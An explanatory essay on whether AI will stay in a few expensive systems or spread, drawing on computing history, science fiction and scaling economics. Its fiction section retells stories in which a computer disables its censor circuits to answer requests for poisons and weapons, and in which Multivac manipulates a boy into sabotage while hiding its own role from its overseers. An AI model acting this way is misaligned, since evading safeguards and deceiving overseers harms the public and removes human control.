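# Will AI be concentrated in a few expensive systems or spread widely, as computing was?

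## How computing moved from mainframes to personal machines, and what is compared with AI

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in large data centres that a handful of companies own or rent, and most people reach them over the internet. Computing began in much the same way. In the 1950s and 1960s, a mainframe was a large central computer that filled a room, cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and served a whole company, university or government office. By the mid-1980s, an office worker or a family could buy a computer and keep it on a desk. AI could follow the same course, with people owning the systems they now rent, or a few operators could continue to supply everyone else.

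People on both sides of this question cite the history of computing. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), likens today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, but adds that AI systems are growing larger, whereas the computers of the 1970s were getting smaller. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) treats the move from mainframes to personal computers as a precedent for shifting part of AI's work onto laptops. Priscilla Li goes furthest, predicting in *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (Novaknown, 2026) that renting AI from a data centre will end as renting computer time did. How far the precedent applies to AI depends on why computing moved to personal machines and how much of it did.

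The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the one-off, expensive computation that produces the weights. Inference is running the finished model, which costs money with every use. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and offers the model only as a service, while an open-weight model is published for anyone to download, run and modify. A local model runs on a machine its user owns, such as a phone, laptop or desktop, and many open-weight models are too large for that. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

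### Why one large machine was the rational choice

In the mainframe era a buyer who spent more on a computer got disproportionately more computing. Herbert Grosch, an early computing specialist, put a number on this in 1953, in a passage that The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reprints. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents. A big electronic machine could do a million of them in an hour for $400, which comes to twenty-five for a cent. From such cases Grosch drew a general rule: to calculate ten times as cheaply, one must calculate a hundred times as fast. Grosch's law, as people came to call it, usually takes this form:

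power = k × price²

Here k is a constant that reflects the technology of the day. If the unit of price is $100,000 and k is 1, a $100,000 machine gives 1 unit of power, and ten of them give 10 units for $1 million. A single $1 million machine gives 10², or 100 units. Dividing both sides of the formula by price shows that power per dollar equals k × price, so doubling the price of a machine also doubles the power each dollar buys.

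Ten departments with $100,000 each would therefore do far better to pool their money than to buy ten small machines. Even if sharing the large machine used up half its capacity, the remaining 50 units would be five times what the ten small machines could deliver. These prices led to centralised computing, whatever people thought of computer centres and those who ran them.

The evidence for an exact square is weaker than the fame of Grosch's law suggests. Kenneth Knight compared the cost and performance of computers from 1944 to 1967 and got an exponent close to Grosch's by fitting a single model to all the years together. The Shape of Code notes that fitting each year separately gives exponents that are not close to Grosch's, and that some later confirmations may be statistical artefacts. The figures also cover only prices and speeds, as there are no reliable data on what manufacturers spent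 to design and build the machines. Knight's data do show economies of scale, though, and that is enough to support the argument for sharing, because any exponent clearly above 1 would have favoured the large machine.

### Time-sharing and the computer utility

Large machines were cheap per calculation but frustrating to use. Under batch processing, the normal method around 1960, a programmer punched a program onto cards, an operator queued it with other people's jobs, and the output came back several hours or several days later, as McCarthy (1983) recalled in *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*. A programmer who misplaced one character had to correct it and wait another day for the result.

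John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, was among the first to press for time-sharing as a remedy. In time-sharing, many users work on one large computer at once through terminals, and the machine switches among them so quickly that each can behave "as though he were in sole control of a computer" (McCarthy, 1983, *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*). The method works because people at keyboards spend most of their time thinking and typing, which leaves the computer free to serve others. Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, the time-sharing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a record of one of his own sessions. It lasted from 10:36 to 11:39 in the morning and used 1.3 minutes of computer time, about two per cent of the session.

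Fano (1964), in *The MAC System*, also described what time-sharing required. An IBM 7094 permanently held a supervisory program in one bank of memory and users' programs in another. A clock interrupted the running program so that the supervisor could give the next user a turn, and special circuits stopped one user's program from overwriting another's. Programs waiting their turn moved to a magnetic drum and back. All this used some of the machine's capacity. Project MAC had 108 typewriter terminals, but the supervisor allowed only 24 to be active at a time, to keep responses prompt.

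In a lecture for MIT's centennial in 1961, which MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes, McCarthy suggested that computing might one day be "organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used but have access to all the programming languages of a very large system, and some would sell services to others. This computer utility would sell computing from central machines, much as power companies sell electricity. Fano compared the computers of the day to early steam engines, which produced great power that nobody could deliver to individuals until electrical distribution arrived.

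Supporters of computer utilities disagreed about who would own them. Martin Greenberger, a management professor at MIT, thought the capital needed for equipment and programs might favour a regulated monopoly. If the utilities stayed private, Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, expected "one or two firms of giant proportions" to dominate. McCarthy (1972), in a paper given in 1970, argued that time-sharing was not a natural monopoly because telephone lines were cheap enough for bureaus to compete across the United States. He saw exclusive possession of programs and files as the main threat to competition. A service can run on large central machines without belonging to one firm, which is also relevant to AI.

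MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric developed Multics together as a prototype computer utility. Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, in *Multics*, date the serious planning to 1964 and say this was the purpose from the start. Corbató and Vyssotsky (1965), in *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, wanted it to run around the clock, seven days a week, as telephone and power systems did. The work took far longer than its sponsors had planned. Bell Labs withdrew in 1969, and General Electric sold its computer business to Honeywell the following year. McCarthy later spoke of MIT's "swamp of over-elaboration", while warning that not everyone would agree. Multics did work, and according to Multicians, a website about the system and its developers, it stayed in use until 2000, but it never became a national utility. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, two of the Bell Labs researchers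 who had worked on it, later wrote a much smaller system, Unix, on a little-used minicomputer.

Simpler versions of the computer utility sold well in the meantime. General Electric and Control Data offered time-sharing to small firms that could not afford a computer, with as many as 500 customers on one machine, Time magazine reported. Campbell-Kelly (2009) recounts in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* that data-processing services of all kinds took more than a quarter of American spending on computing by 1970, but that a recession that year bankrupted many of the new utilities. Shares of University Computing, one of the largest, fell from $186 to $17. The industry recovered, and by 1978 Tymshare, its best-known start-up, was carrying 450,000 sessions a month, according to Quartz.

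There is some evidence that renting computer time displaced buying computers. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008), in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, estimated that computer shipments grew by about 20 per cent a year before 1965 and by about 11 per cent a year from then until 1978, after allowing for prices and the state of the economy. They add that this does not prove time-sharing was the cause. For most of two decades, central machines with many terminals were a viable business, and informed people expected them to prevail.

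### What broke the pattern

Minicomputers came first. In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling the PDP-8 for about $18,000, which a laboratory or a single department could pay from its own budget. The formula above did not hold across different kinds of machine. If it had, an $18,000 machine would have been a poor bargain, with about three per cent of the power of a $100,000 one. Phillip Ein-Dor grouped computers by size and power in *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985), and the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. Each class of computer had its own k in the formula, and a small machine of a newer design could match the value for money of a large one of an older design.

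The microprocessor, which Intel first sold in 1971, put the whole central processor on one chip. Chips are expensive to design but cheap to make in quantity, so a manufacturer that sells millions of them can recover the design cost by adding very little to the price of each. Economies of scale therefore came to depend on the number of identical chips made instead of the size of the computer, and the buyer of one small machine benefited as much as the buyer of a large one. In *Economies of scale in computing* (1987), Haim Mendelson found no economies of scale left in computer prices and concluded that returns were constant. The exponent in Grosch's formula had dropped from 2 to 1. Ten machines at $100,000 each now delivered the same 10 units as one machine at $1 million, so any capacity wasted by sharing was a disadvantage of the large machine.

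This change was separate from the general fall in the price of computing, which was going on all along. A general fall in price gives no reason to prefer large or small machines, but it does let new buyers afford small ones. William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* cites early studies that found computer prices falling by 15 to 30 per cent a year. At 25 per cent a year, the power of a $1 million machine costs about $56,000 after ten years and about $3,200 after twenty. Personal ownership needed both a price that individuals could pay and the end of the penalty for buying small.

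Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that computing moved from mainframes to personal machines once the smaller machines could meet their users' needs within the power limits of a personal device, even though mainframes remained faster throughout, and they draw a parallel with AI. Someone writing a letter, for example, gains nothing from a machine a thousand times faster. One of the main disagreements between the forecasts is whether AI users will also reach a point where a smaller system is good enough.

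Grosch was unimpressed by the new machines, and about twenty-five years after stating his law he defended it in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*. He argued that a $5,000 desktop box could do very little until its owner added disks, memory, printers and software, which brought the total above $5,000. This argument does not support the square law, because the prices of those parts collapsed too. But he was right that owning a computer costs more than the price of the box, and the same reasoning later helped to bring central computing back.

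The first people to want a computer of their own had little practical use for one. In 1975 MITS, a small company in New Mexico, offered the Altair 8800, a microprocessor kit that cost about $400. It came without a keyboard or screen, but thousands of hobbyists ordered it. Enthusiasts near San Francisco formed the Homebrew Computer Club to compare what they had built, and Steve Wozniak showed the first Apple design there. Windows on Theory traces the Apple II of 1977 to these "hardware hackers", some of whom hoped that small, cheap computers would take power away from large institutions. The hobbyists bought a product that established manufacturers saw little reason to make, and their orders paid for its first, nearly useless versions.

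Packaged software then made the machines useful to people who were not enthusiasts. Mainframe customers had largely written their own programs or commissioned them. The time-sharing firms of the 1970s drew subscribers with exclusive software, including financial programs that Campbell-Kelly regards as forerunners of the spreadsheet. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II, went on sale in 1979 for about $100. A program costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, so once a firm had sold enough copies to cover the cost of writing it, an accountant could buy a tool for the price of a few hours' connection to a time-sharing service, instead of needing a subscription or a programming staff. The weights of an AI model are also expensive to produce and cheap to copy, but running a large model takes far more computing than running a spreadsheet.

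By 1983 or 1984, time-sharing no longer made financial sense. The services charged $10 to $20 an hour, and a regular user might spend $300 a month. Campbell-Kelly calculates that a personal computer paid for itself in well under a year. It also responded instantly, needed no telephone line and required almost no maintenance. A few time-sharing companies became consumer networks such as CompuServe, and most of the rest gradually disappeared.

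McCarthy's own forecasts show how hard this was to see coming. In 1961 he expected time-sharing to be the dominant way of using computers by 1965, but Stanford's undergraduates did not switch to it until 1976. In the 1970 paper he described homes with terminals on which people would read newspapers, book flights, shop and publish their own writing, all using a time-shared computer at the other end of a telephone line. Nearly all of those services arrived, but in footnotes added in 2000 he admitted, "I did not anticipate the PC". He had missed it even though, in estimating the terminal's price, he assumed it would contain a minicomputer and integrated-circuit memory, which is most of what goes into a personal computer.

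### What moved and what stayed

The usual version of this history supports those who expect AI to end up on personal machines, but it leaves out what happened to the mainframe, the work it did, and the computer utility.

IBM still develops mainframes for banks, insurers and airlines, and released a new generation, the z17, in 2025. The Shape of Code's claim that the microprocessor wiped out mainframes and minicomputers in the early 1990s is therefore fair for minicomputers but overstated for mainframes. Organisations that gave up mainframes did so slowly. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) followed more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States as they tried out networks of smaller machines, switched to them and finally removed the last mainframe. The data did not support two popular explanations for the delay, that vendors had locked their customers in and that computing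 departments were protecting their territory. The two economists favour a third explanation, which they call co-invention, the work a user must do to fit a new technology to its own operations. For example, a bank that had built its accounts system around a mainframe over twenty years could not buy a ready-made replacement.

Personal computers took over only part of the mainframe's work. They took the small calculations that people had done on time-sharing terminals, and beyond that they mostly created new uses, such as spreadsheets in small offices, word processing, desktop publishing and games. Much of the central work continued even as the number of machines in private hands grew enormously. Payroll is one example. Automatic Data Processing began in 1949 by collecting its customers' time sheets by van, and bought its first computer in 1961. By 2009, a quarter of a century into the age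 of the personal computer, it was preparing the pay of one in six American workers, by Campbell-Kelly's figures.

The computing utility returned with cloud computing, in which customers rent processing, storage and software from large data centres over the internet. Armbrust and colleagues (2010) identified three features that were new for customers: capacity that seemed unlimited and was available on demand, no commitment in advance, and payment for short periods, such as a processor by the hour. This was much like the service McCarthy described in 1961, in which subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used. Campbell-Kelly attributes the return to a reversal of the conditions that had ended time-sharing. Communication had become nearly free, and security problems and constant software upgrades had made it expensive for customers to maintain their own systems.

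An example in MIT Technology Review shows how the balance had shifted toward renting. In 2011 a department of fifty people could set up its own e-mail server for about $3,250 in equipment and licences, while Microsoft's hosted service cost $10 a person each month, or $6,000 a year. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote the article, still recommended renting, because the $3,250 did not include paying someone to run the server, install security updates and keep backups. Grosch had made the same complaint about the $5,000 box. Garfinkel made an exception for word processors and spreadsheets, which still worked better on the user's own machine.

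Nicholas Carr wrote on his blog Rough Type (2015) that most personal computing by then relied on cloud services, and that a device without a connection was close to useless. Computing had moved from central machines to personal ones and then a good part of the way back, although there were more personal machines than ever. Renting began before electronic computers existed. IBM opened a bureau in 1932 to process customers' punched cards, and even then a firm with little work did better to use the bureau, while a firm with a lot did better to own the equipment. Each time since, the choice has depended on how heavily a customer uses the machine, what the connection costs and how much upkeep ownership requires. Whether it is better to rent or own AI at today's prices is a separate question, but the history gives no reason to assume that owning must be better or that the answer will last.

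### Four things that can spread separately

So far, "concentrated" and "spread" have referred to several different things. With AI, four of them can vary independently: who makes the models, who runs them, who uses them, and who sets the rules for their use. Making a model mainly means paying for its training. Running it requires the weights and a machine large enough for inference. Using it may require only a phone and an account. Setting the rules means deciding who gets access, what the model will refuse to do, what it costs, and when it is withdrawn.

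Computing has already been through several combinations of the four.

| | Who makes it | Who runs it | Who uses it | Who decides the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing service, about 1970 | A few computer manufacturers | The service company | Any subscriber with a terminal | The service company |
| Personal computer, about 1985 | Many assemblers, relying on a few makers of chips and operating systems | Its owner | Its owner | Mostly its owner |
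| Closed AI model | Its developer | The developer or a cloud company working with it | Anyone the developer admits | The developer, within the law |
| Open-weight AI model | Its developer | Anyone with a large enough machine | Anyone with such a machine, or a customer of someone who has one | Whoever runs it, within the licence and the law |

Wide use of a system is weak evidence that control over it, or the ability to build it, is also widespread. In 1964 people across the MIT campus used Project MAC's computer every day, and some tried it from Europe, but the supervisory program accepted or refused each call according to who was calling and deducted the time each user's work took from an allotment of minutes. Similarly, a closed AI model may have millions of users, but its operator controls who can use it and how much. An open-weight release gives control over running the model to anyone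 with the hardware, but only the few organisations that can afford the training can make the next one.

The columns also differ in how easily a developer can undo a decision. A developer can change a closed model's rules or switch it off for every user on the same day, but cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

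## How science fiction imagined scarce and plentiful computers

Science fiction imagined both giant shared computers and small personal ones. Much of the genre's work from the 1950s features a machine as big as a city that serves everyone at once. But the 1946 story reviewed in Troynovant's *A Logic Named Joe* has a computer in every home, and Isaac Asimov, the writer most closely associated with the giant machine, also wrote about computers that fit in a pocket. John McCarthy admitted that he had not foreseen the personal computer, and people often say the same of science fiction. The Troynovant reviewer recalls reading this claim about the genre several times, even from well-known science fiction writers.

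### One machine for everyone

Asimov named his giant computer Multivac after UNIVAC, an American commercial computer that became famous in 1952, when the television network CBS used one to forecast Dwight Eisenhower's victory from a small share of the votes. In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac replaces voting altogether. The economist Tyler Cowen outlines the plot in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013). In November 2008 Multivac, half a mile long and three storeys high, absorbs most of the available information about the economy and politics and estimates which candidate will win. It cannot measure some social influences, so it picks one citizen to represent the electorate and asks about such things as the price of eggs. The answers settle the election. The public does not use Multivac, and only one person at each election has contact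 with it, to answer its questions.

Three years later, Asimov reversed that in *All the Troubles of the World* (1958). Its Multivac fills Washington to the suburbs and has extensions in every city and town. It runs the economy and predicts crimes from its records on four billion people, who must disclose their most secret thoughts and deeds when they turn eighteen. Everyone lives within reach of a Multivac station, where they can enter any question in a booth and receive an answer within minutes. An official explains that people who had given up their privacy needed something personal in exchange. Answering the public occupies only about five million of Multivac's quadrillion or more circuits at any moment, which is at most five in every billion.

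Anyone can use the station, but it files every question and answer in the user's record. The plot depends on these records. Multivac forecasts a grave crime in the Manners household, and officials put the father under house arrest and then take him into custody, yet the probability of the crime climbs from 12.3 to 22.4 per cent. The forecast concerns his sixteen-year-old son, Ben, whose records are in his father's file because he is under eighteen. By the time officials work this out, Ben has asked a station how he can help his father. The reply directs him past the guards to a lever that, unknown to him, would burn out a month's worth of circuits. Guards seize him in time because the station kept a copy of the answer. Multivac had arranged the whole affair, and when an official asks what it wants most, it replies that it wants to die.

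Central machines give their operators the advantage of a record of every question, and here that record saves the machine. The official who uncovers the plot expects the record to help only once, since Multivac will learn to leave such things out of its files. The operators can see everything the public asks, but they depend on the machine to report its own part honestly.

In Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), which Creative Computing (1976) reprinted from The New York Times, Multivac no longer has a single location. Separate computers have merged into one after catastrophes that left only five million people alive. Its brain has a hundred parts, joined by wire, optical fibre and microwave, that act as one. Anyone can put a question to any of its nearly one million outlets, roughly one for every five people, but a private interview requires Multivac's consent. People may say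 whatever they like, because Multivac prevents or punishes only actions.

The hero, Ronald Bakst, gains an interview by showing loyalty to the machine, then uses his knowledge of its network to burn it out for good. His colleagues, who had called for freedom, receive the news in silence, and he asks them whether this isn't what they wanted. People in the story, which dates from the same year as the Altair kit, do have computers at home, but these make no difference to who holds power. The only mention of them is Bakst's remark during the interview that his mathematical problem is too hard for "home-computerization".

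E. M. Forster described a similar dependence in "The Machine Stops" (1909), decades before electronic computers. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, medical care and conversation with friends on the other side of the world. Nobody understands the Machine as a whole, whereas Multivac has officials who try to supervise it. When faults appear, people complain and then get used to them. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair itself, the Machine stops, and the inhabitants die. Having equipment in every room doesn't protect them, because all of it depends on the same source.

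### Asimov's small computers

*The Last Question* (1956), also a Multivac story, follows computers over ten trillion years as people keep asking them whether the universe can avoid running down. Asimov starts with a Multivac that has miles of casing. Later each planet has one computer, a Planetary AC, which covers a hundred square miles. These machines grow for a thousand years, until "molecular valves" replace transistors. A generation after that, a family moving to a new world owns a Microvac, which runs the length of their spaceship, flies it, and is almost as complicated as the largest Planetary AC. The real change from mainframes to personal machines also took about a generation and also came from smaller components, but it happened more than a thousand years earlier than Asimov imagined.

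After that, the computers merge again. In the next episode, people carry a two-inch cube that links them to the Galactic AC, a single machine a thousand feet across on a small world of its own. Its successor, the Universal AC, is a globe two feet wide with receptors on every world. Each version designs the next, so no human has any part in making it. In the end humanity fuses with the computer. The machine shrinks at almost every stage, while the number of machines goes from one to one per family and back to one. Asimov does not explain the return to a single computer, but the cube works over any distance, so nobody needs to carry the machine itself. Cheap communication was also one of the reasons Campbell-Kelly gave for the return of central computing as the cloud.

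In a second story from 1958, Asimov's *The Feeling of Power*, everyone has a pocket computer. A congressman uses his to check that nine times seven is sixty-three, and a general has a military model. Nobody can do arithmetic without one, and nobody knows how they work, because computers have long designed other computers. Then a low-grade technician studies some ancient machines and rediscovers multiplication on paper. The general reasons that a spaceship without a computer would take a fifth of the time to build and cost a tenth as much, and that a missile could carry a man instead of a computer, since men are easier to spare. Computers that can do sums are everywhere in the story, but the general values those that can steer a missile above human lives. Owning a computer also doesn't give people the knowledge to understand it or make another.

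Asimov denied that he had missed the small computer. In a 1983 lecture, printed in NASA's *The Impact of Science on Society*, he recalled giving a character in *Foundation* a "tabulator pad" in 1950, when computers covered entire walls. He conceded that he had described only the outside of the pad and still did not know what was inside. He also admitted that science fiction writers had sent ships into space for decades without realising how heavily those ships would rely on computers. Writers could easily imagine a smaller calculator, but few saw that people would put small, cheap computers into almost everything and use them for much more than calculation.

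The usual complaint about science fiction also leaves out robots. In the same lecture Asimov described them as mobile computerised objects, and he had been writing about them since 1939. Each of his robots has its own brain, and in "Robbie" (1940) a family keeps one as a nursemaid. The manufacturers build in the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Intelligent machines are plentiful in these stories, and individuals own them and give them orders, but owners cannot change the manufacturer's rules about which orders a robot will refuse.

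### A logic in every home

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) is the story that best answers the complaint. Will F. Jenkins, who wrote as Murray Leinster, published it in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1946. The Computer History Museum compares its central device, the "logic", to today's personal computers. The logic is a household appliance that looks like a television with keys in place of dials. It makes video calls, plays any broadcast, gives the weather forecast and share prices, keeps accounts and does the children's homework. All of this depends on the "tank", a large building that holds every known fact and every recorded programme and is connected to other tanks around the country. A logic is therefore part personal computer and part terminal. Censor circuits block some requests, and the screen then shows a message that public policy forbids the service.

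The narrator repairs logics. One, which he later names Joe, leaves the factory with a flaw, too small for any gauge to detect, that lets it act on its own. The narrator insists that Joe isn't vicious and wants to work well, which for a logic means answering questions. A family has Joe installed on a Saturday night and leaves it on when they go out the next day. Joe explores the tank, disables the censor circuits and makes other logics display a message inviting people to ask how to do anything they want to do.

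In the repair shop, one of the men jokingly types in a question about how to get rid of his wife. The screen asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then gives a recipe for a poison that kills only blondes and adds that he cannot be convicted. A drunk asks how to hide his drinking, learns that a certain shampoo neutralises alcohol, and makes a fortune by patenting the drink. A boy of fourteen gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. There are fifty-four more robberies than usual in twenty-four hours. That evening the family comes home and turns Joe off, and the offers vanish from every screen.

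On Monday the children turn it on again. Logics now give anyone's age, debts and arrests to whoever types in the name. An engineer gets the answer to a problem his colleagues had worked on for thirty years. Someone else asks how to impose his favourite social system immediately, without asking whether it would work, and a group who consider themselves superior men ask what weapons would let them take over. The narrator thinks working out how to poison someone differs only in degree from working out a cube root, since both answer a question. The same ability produces useful and dangerous answers, so Joe cannot give only the useful ones unless somebody sorts the requests.

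The technicians at the tank are trying to sort them by hand. They have cut off the data on high explosives and are trying to do the same for murder and for the circuits that move money between bank accounts. The narrator tells them to shut down the tank. They can't, because the tank does the computing for every business office, distributes 94 per cent of broadcasts and carries everyone's calls, and people have forgotten how to live without it.

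He then realises that only a logic can operate the relays in the tank, so a logic must be causing the trouble. He asks a coin-operated logic in a restaurant whether a logic could be modified to help with long-term planning. The answer on the screen is that it could, with a microscopic change that has happened only once, by accident. He asks where to find the modified logic and gets the family's address. Joe answers every question, including the one that reveals its location. The narrator drives over, tells the children that their logic is about to break down, connects a spare and takes Joe home to his cellar.

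Switching off one machine solves the problem only because the accident happened once and Joe's changes to the tank lasted only while Joe was on. If people could have copied the flaw, as they can copy a program or the weights of an AI model, finding the first machine would not have been enough.

The narrator, a repairman, keeps Joe instead of destroying it and pays the company for the missing machine. The town is safe again, but he alone now has a machine that will answer any question. He thinks about turning it on just long enough to ask how an old man can avoid staying old. He adds that other people couldn't have the answer, because there has to be room for children to grow up.

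### Why most fictional computers were central

Two writers are too few to show what was typical of the genre. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College in New York State, surveyed stories about computers for the magazine *Computers and Automation* in December 1962. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) lists twenty-eight works of fiction in its bibliography, the oldest from 1872. Most of the machines belong to institutions. Computers choose a president, schedule a railway, run a city's routine services, assign college students to courses and help to keep a dictatorship in power. In one story, a woman who wants to return $86.16 to the tax authorities finds that a computer is in charge.

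Ascher noticed that when a computer was central to the plot, its task usually extended something that real computers already did or that people were considering for them. "Franchise" is an example, since computers were already forecasting elections. This probably explains most of the preference for big shared machines, which belonged to governments, universities and large companies in fiction as they did in reality.

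Like Asimov, who based Multivac on UNIVAC, Leinster worked from existing machines. He started with household appliances, so the computer he imagined, the logic, was a household appliance too. His narrator used to repair televisions, and lists what the logic has replaced, including the telephone, the typewriter, the newspaper, the reference library and the filing clerk.

A single machine also suits a plot because the characters have one opponent, one place to go and one thing to do. Asimov came close to saying so in his introduction to the 1975 story, where he said he had made people few and the machine immensely powerful so that the problem would be "stark and simple". Millions of working home computers would have given him much less to write about. Even Leinster's plot, which does involve home computers, depends on one that malfunctions.

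The survey has gaps that make the genre look more uniform than it was. Ascher did not claim to cover everything, and the list omits "A Logic Named Joe" and "The Last Question". It also leaves out robots, the machines that fictional families were most likely to own. The survey does include a few private computers. A character in Lester del Rey's "Divine Right" (1957) has rebuilt his own to identify a person from five hundred words of writing, but Ascher lists this among the far-fetched or vague uses. Central machines probably dominated stories about computers, but they were not the only kind.

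Several of the stories concern who controls a machine's answers. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist", the designer of a military computer adds a censor circuit, a term Leinster also uses, that makes it solve problems in pure mathematics but respond to military ones with insults. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), the chief programmer of a police state's computer starts a revolution by blaming real acts of rebellion on a man who exists only in the computer's memory. In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), a computer selects the best-qualified president, but a small group uses its knowledge of how the machine works to decide whom it will pick. In all three, people with inside knowledge of the machine hold the power, regardless of who officially owns it.

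Ascher also quotes a 1961 editorial in a local newspaper, which reassured readers who feared a machine takeover that "one can always pull out the plug". Leinster had already given a reason to doubt this. Anyone can unplug Joe, but unplugging the tank is impractical because nobody can do without it.

### Poor forecasts, lasting questions

The stories deserve little weight as forecasts. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, the novelist Ken Liu (2026) argues that writers can only choose among the technologies competing in their own time, before chance events settle which one wins. His main example is American cars around 1900, when about 40 per cent ran on steam, 38 per cent on electricity and 22 per cent on petrol. A sensible observer would have bet on steam or electricity. Multivac was a similarly sensible bet, because in 1955 large computers were much better value than small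 ones and nothing on the market suggested that this would change.

Leinster described a networked home computer about thirty years before people could buy one, so Liu goes too far in saying that science fiction can never predict the future. But that success doesn't show that Leinster had a reliable method. Magazines printed so many different futures that one of them was likely to resemble whatever happened, and people now remember that one. For the same reason, stories about a single superhuman machine or a robot in every house are not evidence of whether AI will stay concentrated or spread.

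Liu values the genre for its metaphors, which give people a way to think about technology that does not exist yet. These stories also provide specific cases in which the size of the machine, the number of people who may ask it questions, and the limits on its answers vary separately. Every home in Leinster's town has a logic before, during and after the crisis, and the loss of the censor circuits causes the crisis. The Multivac of "All the Troubles of the World" is fully centralised, yet it lets people ask whatever they like and gives a trusting boy directions for sabotage.

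## The case that the strongest AI will stay in a few expensive systems

People who expect the strongest AI to stay in a few large systems argue that ability rises with the amount of computation, that only a handful of companies can pay for the most computation, and that being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. They accept that small models will run on laptops and phones, but they expect frontier models to remain in data centres that few can afford, and they think the gap between the two will matter.

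Some people who expect this outcome don't want it. Barak, who works on AI safety, writes on the blog Windows on Theory that concentration of power, in a few organisations or in the AI itself, could be the "default path". He accepts that more computation produces more intelligence, and fears that the few who can afford the largest systems will capture all the economic value those systems create. But he thinks that people, institutions and legislators can still choose a different outcome.

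People who want central control of AI usually appeal to safety. As Barak describes their view, AI is so powerful that a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI has to be in charge of it. He replies that governments have often pointed to threats, including real ones such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, to justify taking away freedoms, and that in hindsight giving up freedom for safety was a bad trade.

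The position of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is less clear. He has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, but this only describes where the AI would run, and there could be one such country or a dozen. Barak asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule that country. Amodei has also suggested, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, which Barak finds close to a benevolent dictatorship.

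### More computation, more ability

Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and how well it performs. A company can therefore estimate what a larger model will be able to do before paying to train it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from computation alone. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of computation from the effects of release date, which reflects methods the whole field shares, and of developer, which reflects methods a company keeps to itself.

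At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The training computation of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth a 7.5-fold increase. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training computation) + other effects

Here y is the test score as a fraction, and the other effects come from the date, the developer and the individual model. With these held fixed, a model that scores 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent with ten times the computation, 83 per cent with a hundred times and 91 per cent with a thousand times.

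The same figures support the objection that returns diminish, since each step costs ten times as much as the last and adds fewer points. This is partly because scores on the test cannot exceed 100 per cent. But steady progress requires spending to keep multiplying, and Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow markedly if computation grows more slowly. Diminishing returns would not put a smaller spender ahead, though they could make the lead less valuable.

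The leader also does not keep any particular ability to itself for long. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold during the study. The data end only six months after the first reasoning models appeared and count only the computation used in training, so they provide little evidence about the effect of using more computation on each answer.

### Who can pay for training

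Training is a fixed cost, the same however many people use the model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, compare this with the much lower cost of running the model for each customer. The average cost per customer is:

average cost = training cost / number of customers + running cost per customer

If training a model costs $1 billion, a developer with a million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. The same model can plan holidays, check computer code and edit text, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries. A company with more customers can charge less or put more money into its next model.

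Training costs resemble the cost of designing a microprocessor more than they resemble Grosch's law. Design costs favoured manufacturers that sold many copies, but the copies could still go into small machines. Similarly, training costs limit who can make a frontier model, but they do not by themselves keep the model in a data centre, since its developer could publish the weights.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computation used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on computation for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. If that trend continued, the computation for a model trained in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Korinek and Vipra expected the growth to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

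Spending on data centres is easier to observe. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. These totals show how much a new competitor would have to raise to match the leaders' capacity, but not what a frontier model costs, because much of the equipment will serve customers instead of training models.

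Revenue also helps to pay for the next round of computation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls this a flywheel and calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026.

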